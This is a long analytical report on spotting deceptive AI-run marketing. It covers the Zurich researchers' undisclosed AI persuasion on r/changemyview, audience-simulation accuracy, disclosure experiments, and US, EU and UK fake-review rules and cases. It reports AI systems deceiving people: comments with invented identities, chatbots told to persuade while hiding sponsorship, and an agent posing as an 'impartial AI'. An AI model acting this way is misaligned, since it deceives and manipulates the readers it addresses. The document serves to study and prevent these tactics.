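Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI-written comments to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The study is a rare case in which undisclosed AI persuaded an audience that later learned who had written to it and why, although it was not a marketing campaign.

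The anonymous researchers described their method in the extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Some replies drew only on the original post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. A third group came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted sixteen replies, and an AI judge picked the one to publish.

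The general replies won deltas 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. These figures cover 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers left out those that were later deleted. They reported that no user had raised the concern that AI might be writing the comments.

Many of the comments in the Reddit experiment relied on a false identity. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that 42.9% claimed a first-person social, professional or experiential identity. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted one account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and another that wrote as a Black man criticising the Black Lives Matter movement.

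The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and called it psychological manipulation. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they wrote that people did not come to the forum to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented on. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers defended the study as low-risk and valuable but decided not to publish the results.

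The researchers themselves came close to stating the result of an informed-audience test. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". This could mean that members would have found the arguments less convincing, or that they would have behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment. It could also mean that the moderators would have removed the comments, since the forum banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written text.

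The outcry shows that many people objected to how they had been treated, but not how many would have withheld a delta had they known. The researchers didn't run a version that disclosed the AI, and the published accounts don't mention anyone asking the people who had awarded deltas whether they still found the arguments convincing. Readers commenting under Retraction Watch's article disagreed about whether authorship mattered. One thought it was irrelevant because everyone on the forum used a pseudonym, while another said their willingness to change their mind depended on talking to a real person.

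An agent running the test should separate disbelief in the message, which is evidence of deception, from resentment of it, which may instead point to manipulation or a nuisance. A survey can easily blur the two, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) shows. In that experiment, people talked to an AI assistant with a hidden incentive, learned what the incentive was, and then rated whether this had changed their opinion of the agent "and/or the information it provided". A high rating could reflect a changed opinion of either one. The paper does not report the answers.

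Considering each fact separately also helps. The decisive fact about the shelter worker's comment is that nobody had the experience it described, which would matter just as much if a human had invented the story. Another comment in Jaidka and Ahmed's collection claimed no identity and defended Costco's chicken partly by citing how many the company sells. A reader could check the sales figures regardless of who cited them. But the comment also called the seasoning "actually perfect", and a reader who knew the author had never tasted anything would probably give that praise no weight.

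### Prejudice and relevance

An informed audience may react to facts unrelated to the quality of the message. Some readers would think less of a sound budgeting tip if they knew that a woman, a foreigner or a machine had written it. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an openly labelled AI account that posted fact-checks under YouTube videos. One user answered a comment with "CHATGPT" and laughing emojis and didn't engage further. The researchers thought it highly likely that the label had put some people off. YouTube also removed many of the early comments, perhaps because they were identified as a bot's or because they contained links.

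But people may find some arguments more credible when AI delivers them than when a human does, according to *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), which reports on Stanford research into political messages. An agent could exploit this by stressing that an "impartial AI" had compared the available apps while leaving out that it worked for one of them.

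One remedy is to count only facts that are relevant to the audience's decision. A fact about the speaker is relevant if it changes how strongly the message supports its conclusion. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the budgeting app is good. An independent user would recommend a good app 60% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so a recommendation from that user raises the probability to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. The company's agent would recommend the app whether it was good or bad, so its recommendation leaves the probability at 50%. A reader who mistook the agent for an independent user and then learned who wrote the reply would therefore have reason to return to 50%, without any prejudice against the agent.

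Knowing that the writer is an AI matters for a claim like "I've used this for a year", but not for a statement that $12 a month comes to $144 a year. The writer's nationality would make no difference to that calculation either.

This version of the test is less easily skewed by irrelevant reactions, but it gives the agent an excuse to dismiss inconvenient ones as prejudice. It is also narrower than the law, since the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified. Someone may refuse to buy from a company because of how it treats its workers, even though that has no bearing on whether its app works. The agent therefore has to count facts as relevant if they matter to the audience's reasonable purposes, as well as those about product quality. A sensible safeguard is to always treat some facts as relevant, such as who is paying, what the sender gains, and anything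 the audience has explicitly asked to know. On r/changemyview, the rule on AI-written comments had already settled that authorship was relevant.

### Secrets that people expect

Much honest communication hides something. A chief executive signs a letter that a speechwriter drafted, and a company keeps a new product secret until launch day. A test that flagged every such case would produce so many false alarms that nobody would use it.

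Most ghostwriting passes this test because readers know that executives have help. But readers do assume that the executive agrees with the letter. The FTC applies the same reasoning to an actor who says, reading from a script, that a fitness machine is the best he has ever tried. Viewers will take this as his own opinion, so he must actually hold it. The agent may therefore tidy up a real customer's testimonial if the customer approves the wording and the changes don't distort their experience, but it can't write the praise first and then look for a customer to attach it to.

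Surprise launches are more difficult. A person who buys the current version a week before its replacement appears might well have waited if they had known, so the individual purchase seems to fail the test. Bok's approach helps here because she considers whether people could openly debate and accept a practice in advance, even if they can't know about each instance. Buyers generally understand that companies don't announce products early, and many enjoy the surprise. That acceptance covers staying silent about a launch, but not telling a customer who asks about a new version that none is planned, or selling a yearly subscription to a service that the company will close next month.

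### Honest about the sender, wrong about the product

The message "We make this app, and 12,000 households trust it" is open about its source, but it is still deceptive if nobody has counted the households. The informed-audience test changes only what people know about the sender, so it can't detect a false claim that everyone believes. Adding the truth about the households to the facts given to the audience would solve this only if the agent already knew it.

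Jaidka and Ahmed found that nearly three-quarters of the persuasive AI-written comments they studied appealed to outside sources such as laws or research. They argue that requiring disclosure would not by itself address how such comments build credibility. A reader can't tell from an AI label whether the cited research exists. Passing this test should therefore never be enough to approve a tactic, and the agent needs to check the claims separately.

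### How a tactic can pass while still deceiving

The simplest trick is to disclose where few people will look. The FTC gives the example of an influencer who mentions a sponsor only on her profile page, where people reading her posts can easily miss it. In another example, readers must click a link labelled "more" to see the disclosure but not the recommendation. In a third, the platform's own label appears for five seconds in small white text on a light background. An agent that checks only whether a disclosure exists would approve all three posts. It should check how the finished post looks on both a phone and a computer, and check again wherever the post is shared, because a label on the original may disappear in a repost.

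A disclosure can also be prominent but misleading. The FTC gives the example of a reviewer who discloses that a developer gave her a 99-cent game for free but not that it also paid her $50. The partial disclosure is arguably worse than silence, since it suggests that the free game was all she received. The agent might similarly sign its forum reply "a friend of the app" or "AI-assisted". Both are true in a sense, but neither tells readers that the company is recommending its own product. A clear label can be short, and the FTC said that it did not intend to rule out even "#Ad". A useful check is to show someone only the label and ask who is behind the message and what the sender gains.

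It is harder to check whether the agent has imagined the right audience. Suppose 70% of a forum thread's readers are regulars, and 3% of them don't realise that the account belongs to the company. The other 30% arrive from search engines, and 60% of them don't realise it. Overall, about 20% of readers are unaware (0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 60%). An agent that imagines only "experienced forum users" will estimate 3% and see no problem. It can also miss the problem by assuming that everyone knows the internet is full of marketing. When a video-game trade group argued that players know influencers get early access to games, the FTC answered that players still wouldn't know what a particular influencer had received, which might be a large payment.

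To make it harder for the agent to pick a convenient audience, the principal can require it to define the audience from targeting settings and traffic figures before drafting the message, and to test the message separately on the least informed group of any real size. Bok's advice to consult the people affected also helps, because it is harder to pick real newcomers for convenience than to imagine convenient ones.

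The list of facts can also be wrong from the start. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports that in the Zurich experiment, the researchers' prompts falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. A model that imagined an informed audience would have pictured willing volunteers and found little for them to object to. A marketing agent can be misled in the same way by a brief that states that "all our reviewers know they're being quoted", or describes the purpose of a campaign as "helping people discover better tools". The agent should check who is paying, who agreed and what the campaign is meant to achieve against contracts, consent records and the original assignment, which are harder to reword than a brief.

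## How accurately can an agent predict what an informed audience would think?

The informed-audience test depends on estimates of the share of readers who are unaware of the sender and purpose (*u*) and the share of those readers who would change their judgement if they knew (*r*). Researchers have often compared language models' predictions with real people's answers, though rarely in marketing. Others have measured how much real audiences notice.

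### Predicting the effect of a disclosure

Estimating *r* means predicting how much readers' judgements would change if they learned the facts about the sender. Social scientists call such a change a treatment effect. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a large test of whether a model can predict these effects. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the messages and survey questions from 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They also gave it descriptions of hypothetical respondents and asked how those respondents would answer.

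GPT-4 was good at ranking interventions from weak to strong. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects in an earlier version of the work. The correlation was much lower for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. A ranking is enough to choose between two wordings of a label, but an agent that flags any message that misleads 10% of its readers needs to know the size of the effect.

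Models sometimes understate effects, so halving every prediction would not solve the problem. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers in real headline tests by the website Upworthy. A predicted shift of 10 points would mean a real shift of 5 points if the model exaggerates as much as GPT-4 did, but about 26 points if it understates as much as the model in the headline tests. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently reproduce their size.

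The newest models do better, at least in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for forecasts that used the average effect from the other papers.

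On a yes-or-no question that splits readers evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so Astra's median error corresponds to less than 3 points. Some forecasts missed by much more. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 0.146 standard deviations, or 7 points. The models had detailed research plans, and their forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. A forum reply and a rough idea of who reads the forum would give a model much less information.

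A company's simulated audience may match an old customer survey and still not react realistically to a disclosure. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. Their three models, all small and fairly old, matched people's answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

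The largest errors were in predicting what people did rather than what they believed. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in the simulated answers. A marketing agent could make a similar error by assuming that everyone who trusts a labelled post less will decide not to install the app.

### Too little variety

A message can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority, so the agent has to predict how reactions vary as well as the average reaction. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested "digital twins", models prompted with one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins and the people they modelled took part in the same 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared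 with 0.746 for models given only a person's demographic details and 0.629 for random answers.

The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Adding more twins would not help much, because the error comes from the model rather than the sample size.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's, so an agent relying on them could miss the readers who react most strongly. Suppose no reader of a post knows who wrote it, and finding out lowers their trust by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 16. Readers lose interest in the app if their trust falls by more than 25 points. If the changes are normally distributed, about 11% of readers lose interest. Using a simulated audience with the correct average but half the standard deviation,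 the agent would estimate 0.6% and see no problem.

Models can exaggerate differences between groups while understating the variety within them. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites earlier audits in which simulated respondents varied too little overall and simulated members of minority groups were too alike. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real people from two large surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A team using the models to find the group that held a view most strongly would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones.

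In Chen and colleagues' study, the more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. But all four models matched the overall spread of opinion much better when they gave a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one. A marketing agent would probably be more accurate if it estimated the share of newcomers who would think a customer wrote the post than if it role-played newcomers one at a time and counted their answers.

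Direct evidence on marketing is scarce. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that little is known about how well digital twins predict people's responses to new advertisements and claims.

### What real audiences notice

The value of *u* can be very high for native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the articles or posts around it. According to an article published by Truth in Advertising, a watchdog group, typically fewer than one in four people can identify native advertising on a news site. In one experiment, fewer than 10% of readers recognised a sponsored article as commercial, even though it carried a disclosure.

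The wording and position of an advert's label make a large difference to whether readers notice and understand it. University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes an experiment in which readers were seven times more likely to identify an advert labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than one labelled "brand voice" or "presented by". In a second study, which used eye tracking, 40% of viewers looked at a label at the top of the page and 90% looked at one in the middle.

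Recognition was much higher in *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, an experiment with 3,149 adolescents. Without a disclosure, 65% recognised a social media post as an advert. A partial disclosure raised this to 69% and a full one to 80%, so *u* was 35% with no disclosure and 20% with a full one. The agent therefore can't apply a figure from news articles to social media, or assume that a disclosure brings *u* down to zero.

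People notice manipulation more often when they have a neutral version to compare it with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 participants compared manipulative chatbot answers with neutral ones and recognised the manipulation in 82.9% of cases, rising to 91% for answers that favoured a brand. An agent comparing its labelled and unlabelled drafts also sees both versions, but ordinary readers see only one, so the agent could easily overestimate what they will notice.

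### The sponsored-book experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive after the study. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

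Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score below is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
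| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its intent. Those who noticed could usually tell which books it had promoted.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The low detection score suggests that many participants never connected the labels with the advice they were getting, though others may have understood the sponsorship and not minded. The chatbots praised sponsored books and added caveats about the others or described them flatly. Participants chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbots did this. A "Sponsored" label does not disclose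 how the chatbot treated the other books, so a label with little effect does not show that the message was harmless.

The end of the experiment resembled an informed-audience test. Participants first chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the study was about, and let everyone choose again. In each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, it fell by 1.2 points, which could have been chance.

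This probably understates how many people would have chosen differently if they had known from the start, because they had already settled on a book and could exchange it only for a dollar, not for another book. But some may have taken the dollar because they resented the experiment. People who had seen labels throughout changed their minds as much as the others, so the final explanation evidently added something the labels had not conveyed.

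*LLMAdBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which users often failed to recognise personalised adverts in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred answers that didn't disclose them. That preference doesn't make the undisclosed adverts honest, because readers can't object to adverts they haven't noticed.

### When a label lowers trust

A fall in trust when a label appears does not prove that the unlabelled message was deceptive, as a large field experiment shows. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with an Asian car-sales website to test summaries of customer reviews on 152,634 users. They presented the results at a Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026. Users saw either no summary or one of six versions, which differed in whether they included weaknesses and whether they carried an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label.

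When a summary covered both strengths and weaknesses, adding the AI label raised the rate of dealer appointment requests from 2.5% to 3.0%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38 in groups of similar size. When the summary mentioned only strengths, purchases barely changed with the label (85 without it and 87 with it), while appointment requests fell slightly.

Choi and colleagues think shoppers gave the AI credit for having read many reviews, so the strengths seemed convincing enough to investigate but the weaknesses seemed too serious to ignore before spending about $62,000. If they are right, the label reduced purchases by making the summary more believable. The unlabelled summary did not necessarily deceive anyone, and shoppers may have trusted the AI too much.

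The result should be treated with caution because the pattern depends on only a couple of the groups, as Holtz (2026) pointed out when discussing the study at the same conference in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*. With so many groups to compare, some differences could also arise by chance.

A label can lower trust by correcting a false belief, but it can also trigger a prejudice, draw attention to a flaw or make an ordinary message look suspicious. To show that the unlabelled message deceived people, a researcher needs evidence that they were wrong about its source and that correcting the mistake changed their decision. The simplest way to check what people believed is to ask those who saw the unlabelled version who they think wrote it and what the writer gains. If 95% already know that the company wrote it, a large fall in trust after labelling must come mostly from something other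 than correcting a false belief about the source.

A third version with an equally prominent but irrelevant label can also help by showing how much any label puts people off. The human-editor label partly served this purpose in the car experiment. Purchases of cars with balanced summaries rose to 97 with that label, so people were not simply reacting badly to labels.

### Alternatives to imagining an audience

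Instead of relying on its own picture of the reader, an agent can use a panel of simulated readers or ask real people. Its options measure different things:

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of varied simulated readers | Possible reactions, within minutes | Errors in size and too little variety |
| Small survey of real people | What readers believe about the source, which gives *u* | Too few people to detect moderate changes in judgement |
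| Split test with and without disclosure | The net change in judgement, close to *u* × *r* | Needs hundreds of people, and can't explain the change |

A small survey is often the best value for money. If 100 people from the intended audience read the forum reply and say who they think wrote it, the agent can estimate *u* to within about 10 percentage points. The agent can use a simulated panel beforehand to identify possible misunderstandings to ask about.

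In a split test, different people see the message with and without the disclosure, chosen at random. Suppose the agent expects 60% of people to trust the undisclosed recommendation and wants to detect a fall to 50%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385,

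or 770 in total. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about the same size. Even with 770 people, the test would overlook a real 10-point fall one time in five.

Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% would take about 1,560 people per version. A change in installs is even harder to detect because few readers install the app. If 2% install it after the undisclosed version and 1.8% after the disclosed one, detecting the difference would take about 73,000 people per version.

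With 50 people per version, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the test could find no difference even if the tactic were seriously deceptive. The agent should treat such a result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

A split test on the real forum would also deceive the people who saw the undisclosed version. Salvi and colleagues instead recruited people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and explained the experiment afterwards. They paid each participant $2, so testing 770 people at the same rate would cost $1,540 before fees. That is too much for one forum reply but reasonable for a type of message the agent plans to send thousands of times.

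An agent can also combine human and simulated answers. Persson and colleagues propose collecting both for the same experiment to learn how a model's answers relate to people's. The agent can then correct the model's predictions for new messages. In the headline data, a flexible version of this correction closed the gap between the simulated and human effects. Persson and colleagues also recommend averaging several of the model's answers for each simulated person, because one answer can be noisy.

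The correction works only if the model's answers capture everything about the disclosure that affects people, and if those answers relate to people's responses in the same way for the new message. A correction learned from headlines might fail for a fake personal story. Persson and colleagues conclude that new interventions still need human checking. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and model predictions.

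No published study has measured the error rate of the full informed-audience test on marketing tactics. Such a study would need varied tactics, evidence from real audiences about which ones deceived them, and the agent's verdict on each tactic before it saw that evidence. It would also need to include tactics the agent drafted itself, since an agent may judge its own plans too kindly.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent flags any message with a predicted shift of 10 points or more, and its prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 points, roughly the size of Astra's errors in the economics studies. It would miss about a third of messages with a real shift of 13 points, but only about 2% of those with a real shift of 25 points. It would also wrongly flag about a quarter of messages with a real shift of 5 points. A principal with a limited budget for human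 testing should therefore spend it on the messages whose predicted shifts are closest to 10 points.

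## Is the speaker real, and independent of the seller?

In the speaker check, an AI marketing agent asks whether each apparent speaker exists, had the experience described, and is as independent of the seller as they seem. It can often answer from its own records, because it opened the accounts, made the payments and wrote the words. Answering this way usually takes less guesswork than predicting how an informed audience would react.

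### Six questions about every voice

Suppose the budgeting app's agent plans a web page of customer quotes, a batch of app-store reviews and replies in several forum threads. It first lists every voice the audience will think it is hearing. The list includes the names under the quotes and the accounts behind the replies, but also a publicist who signs an email, a website that awards the app a badge, and the followers counted on a profile. The agent then asks six questions about each voice:

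1. **Does this person exist?** The agent looks for the name in the customer database and in the list of accounts that it or its contractors have opened. A name that appears only in the second is probably an invented customer.
2. **Did they use the product?** Orders and usage logs should show that they used it before they praised it, and for long enough. "Six months with this app" fails if the customer joined last week.
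3. **Are these their views?** The draft history shows who first wrote the words and whether the speaker approved them.
4. **Are they paid, employed or related?** Payments, free subscriptions and the payroll answer most of this. Family ties rarely appear in company records, so the agent may have to ask.
5. **Is the tie visible?** The agent looks at the finished post as the audience will see it.
6. **Do ten voices stand for ten people?** The agent groups the accounts by who controls them and counts the controllers.

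The agent has reason to refuse a tactic that uses an invented customer, and to change one that hides that the speaker works for the seller. If there is no record of the speaker's purchase, the agent has reason to ask about it.

The sixth question matters because people treat agreement as evidence, so a set of posts can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true. In the earlier example, one independent user's recommendation raised a reader's confidence in the app from 50% to about 86%, or odds of 6 to 1. Three independent users would raise the odds to 6³ to 1, or 99.5%. But the reader's confidence should be only 86% if one enthusiastic user wrote all three posts under different names, and 50% if the company wrote them.

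The records must come from the systems that handle orders, payments and accounts, because an agent's own notes can contain false claims, as they did in the AI Village.

A fictional speaker can praise the app without deceiving anyone if, like a cartoon piggy bank, nobody would think it is a customer. FTC staff say in their published answers about the agency's rule on reviews that the rule doesn't ban all AI-generated avatars. An avatar's testimonial breaks the rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. But the staff warn that an avatar might still violate the FTC Act by deceiving people, for example if viewers take its face for the customer's.

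### The American rule on reviews and testimonials

A US regulation, the Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials (16 CFR Part 465), covers several of these questions. It took effect on 21 October 2024 and, unlike the endorsement guides, has direct legal force. Courts can impose penalties for knowing violations. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) puts the maximum at more than $53,000 per violation.

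A consumer review, in the rule, appears on a site or page set up to collect reviews. A testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to take as the view or experience of a customer or celebrity. If the company copies an app-store review into an advert, the review becomes a testimonial. The provisions match the speaker check as follows:

| Question | Section | What the rule prohibits |
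|---|---|---|
| Does the person exist, and did they use the product? | 465.2 | Writing, creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, never used the product, or had a different experience |
| Are these their views? | 465.4 | Rewarding reviews on condition that they are positive or negative |
| Are they employed or related, and is the tie visible? | 465.5 | Certain reviews and testimonials from insiders and their relatives without a clear disclosure |
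| Is the reviewer independent? | 465.6 | Presenting a website or organisation the company controls as an independent source of reviews |
| Do ten voices stand for ten people? | 465.8 | Buying or selling fake followers, likes or views to misrepresent influence |

Section 465.7 deals with missing voices. A company may not, for example, threaten reviewers with groundless lawsuits to make them take down bad reviews.

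An agent should not treat the gaps in the rule as permission. Section 465.2 covers false accounts of an experience but not false opinions, so it does not cover a real user who falsely claims to like the app. Section 465.5 concerns insiders, while hired influencers' ties to the seller fall under the disclosure law that the informed-audience test draws on. The FTC (2024) also dropped a proposed section on reusing one product's reviews for a substantially different product. The agent can still catch that tactic with the second question if it asks about the exact product being advertised.

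A company may offer a discount for a review, even if it expects praise, as long as it doesn't require or imply that the review must be positive. In one of the FTC staff's examples, offering customers $5 off to "tell us how much you loved" a restaurant breaks the rule. Adding a disclosure to a paid five-star review doesn't fix the violation.

A company that buys reviews is liable if it knew or should have known they were false. FTC staff do not expect it to investigate every review, but they expect it to notice warning signs, such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase or describe the wrong product. The speaker check should be stricter, because software can easily match thousands of reviewers to orders, and a fake review misleads readers whether or not the company had reason to suspect it.

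### Europe, and laws on synthetic performers

Other jurisdictions ask similar questions but place the duties differently:

| Law | In effect from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law (SB 1001) | 1 July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended | 28 May 2022 | Traders may not submit or commission false reviews |
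| California's digital replica law (AB 2602) | 1 January 2025 | Some contracts that let a company replace a performer with a digital copy are unenforceable |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (consumer provisions) | 6 April 2025 | Businesses may not submit or commission fake reviews, or reviews that conceal an incentive |
| New York's synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers must conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer they know is in an advert |

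The EU and UK rules require more verification than the American rule. A trader in the EU who states that reviews come from real customers must take reasonable and proportionate steps to check that they do. In the UK, businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The American rule does not require a retailer that merely hosts reviews to investigate them.

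The EU directive also bars traders from falsely presenting themselves as consumers. That covers a forum reply in which the agent poses as an ordinary user, even if the reply isn't a review.

The New York law addresses adverts that show an invented, realistic person who isn't a recognisable copy of anyone. If the agent generates a video of a smiling woman using the app, it must disclose that she is synthetic. The law covers performances that people see, so it does little about an invented customer who appears only as a name under a written quote. California's AB 2602 protects real performers from unfair contracts for digital copies of themselves. Neither law settles whether a testimonial is genuine, since a properly labelled synthetic actor can still recite praise that no customer gave.

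### What the 2026 cases turned on

American enforcement was slow to start. The FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025. According to Near Media's *5-Star Fraud*, the recipients included three personal injury law firms and an accountant. The first public cases under the rule came in 2026. Most of the claims described below are government allegations, not court findings.

TruHeight sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. The FTC's complaint against the company, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, alleges that employees wrote numerous five-star reviews on its website without having used the products. One review described a 13-year-old daughter who had grown an inch. The company also offered buyers a 10% discount for a five-star review with a photograph. Those reviewers were real customers, so they would pass the first question and perhaps the second, but their discount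 depended on the rating.

TruHeight also used about 176 Facebook and Instagram accounts that posed as real people and posted comments written with ChatGPT. The National Law Review lists these accounts among the alleged violations of the rule. But in the final complaint, the counts under the rule cover only the reviews, and the accounts appear under the general ban on deception. This may be because the emails about the accounts date from 2023, before the rule took effect. TruHeight settled, and the FTC suspended most of the $4 million judgment because the company and its owners could pay only $750,000.

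Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, allegedly invented both local repair firms and their customers. According to the Department of Justice, the company listed more than 15,000 fake firms on Google. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) identifies the address of one "electrical service" in Texas as that of a doughnut shop. A reviewer named Lance Smith gave five stars to 29 of these firms in different cities at around the same time. He was not in the company's customer database, and the owner responded to one of his reviews by thanking "James".

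Digital Forensics sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim pays. The FTC alleged that the company took at least $60 million for services it did not perform. It also charged the company under the rule with creating and buying fake reviews, alleging that employees posted some and paid outsiders posted others. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *The Scam After The Scam* (2026) describes how rideshare drivers collected paperwork with the company's name on it, photographed the paperwork in front of an unoccupied office building, and posted reviews as if they were satisfied customers leaving a meeting. Every driver would have passed a check that accepted a real name and an original photograph as proof.

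In its case against GovAssist, which sold passport services, the FTC alleged that the company's website presented fabricated reviews on another platform as the views of real customers. It charged this as ordinary deception rather than under the rule. The Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains the choice by noting that the fake-review provisions apply to those who write, create, buy or sell the reviews, and that nothing in the complaint identifies who did. The FTC could add charges under the rule if it finds out.

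That explanation is a lawyer's inference, and accounts of the complaint conflict. The Legal 500's *FTC Charges Marketer With Using Deceptive Search Advertising And Fake Reviews* (2026) reports that the FTC did accuse the defendants of posting the fakes. If so, the missing rule charges are harder to explain. Either way, the agent still needs to check the speaker when somebody else wrote the five-star reviews, because it makes a claim of its own when it tells people that real customers left them.

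The responsibility of companies that make writing tools is less settled. In December 2025, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the FTC set aside an order that had barred Rytr, an AI writing company, from offering a service for generating reviews. This did not change the rule for a business that posts generated reviews as if customers had written them. An agent that drafts a review, chooses a name for it and publishes it does much more than Rytr did.

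### Players and publicists

Trap Plan, a video game marketing company, published an account of how it had promoted *War Robots: Frontiers* on Reddit. Its staff made over 40 posts in the style of players who had just discovered the game, according to Kotaku's *Company Used Fake Reddit Posts To Advertise Game, Then Deleted The Evidence*. Notebookcheck put the total at about 100 posts and comments. Pavel Beresnev, Trap Plan's chief executive, wrote that "most players didn't even realize they were part of a marketing effort."

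The staff had played the game and recorded their own footage, so the posts may have described real experiences. They still fail the speaker check, because they hid the staff's tie to the company and made it seem that more independent people were involved than there were. Beresnev later told Kotaku that the company had meant to avoid bots and fake accounts, and that the game's developer had neither commissioned nor endorsed the activity. Even if both statements are true, readers still mistook marketers for unconnected players. This is astroturfing, making organised promotion look like the spontaneous views of unconnected people.

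Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, did the reverse. Journalists would have expected its commercial role, but it pitched stories to them through invented representatives, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) adds that these representatives had their own names, email addresses and biographies. One headshot still carried the watermark of This Person Does Not Exist, a website that generates faces, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). The agency admitted using the fake publicists, and its clients said they hadn't known.

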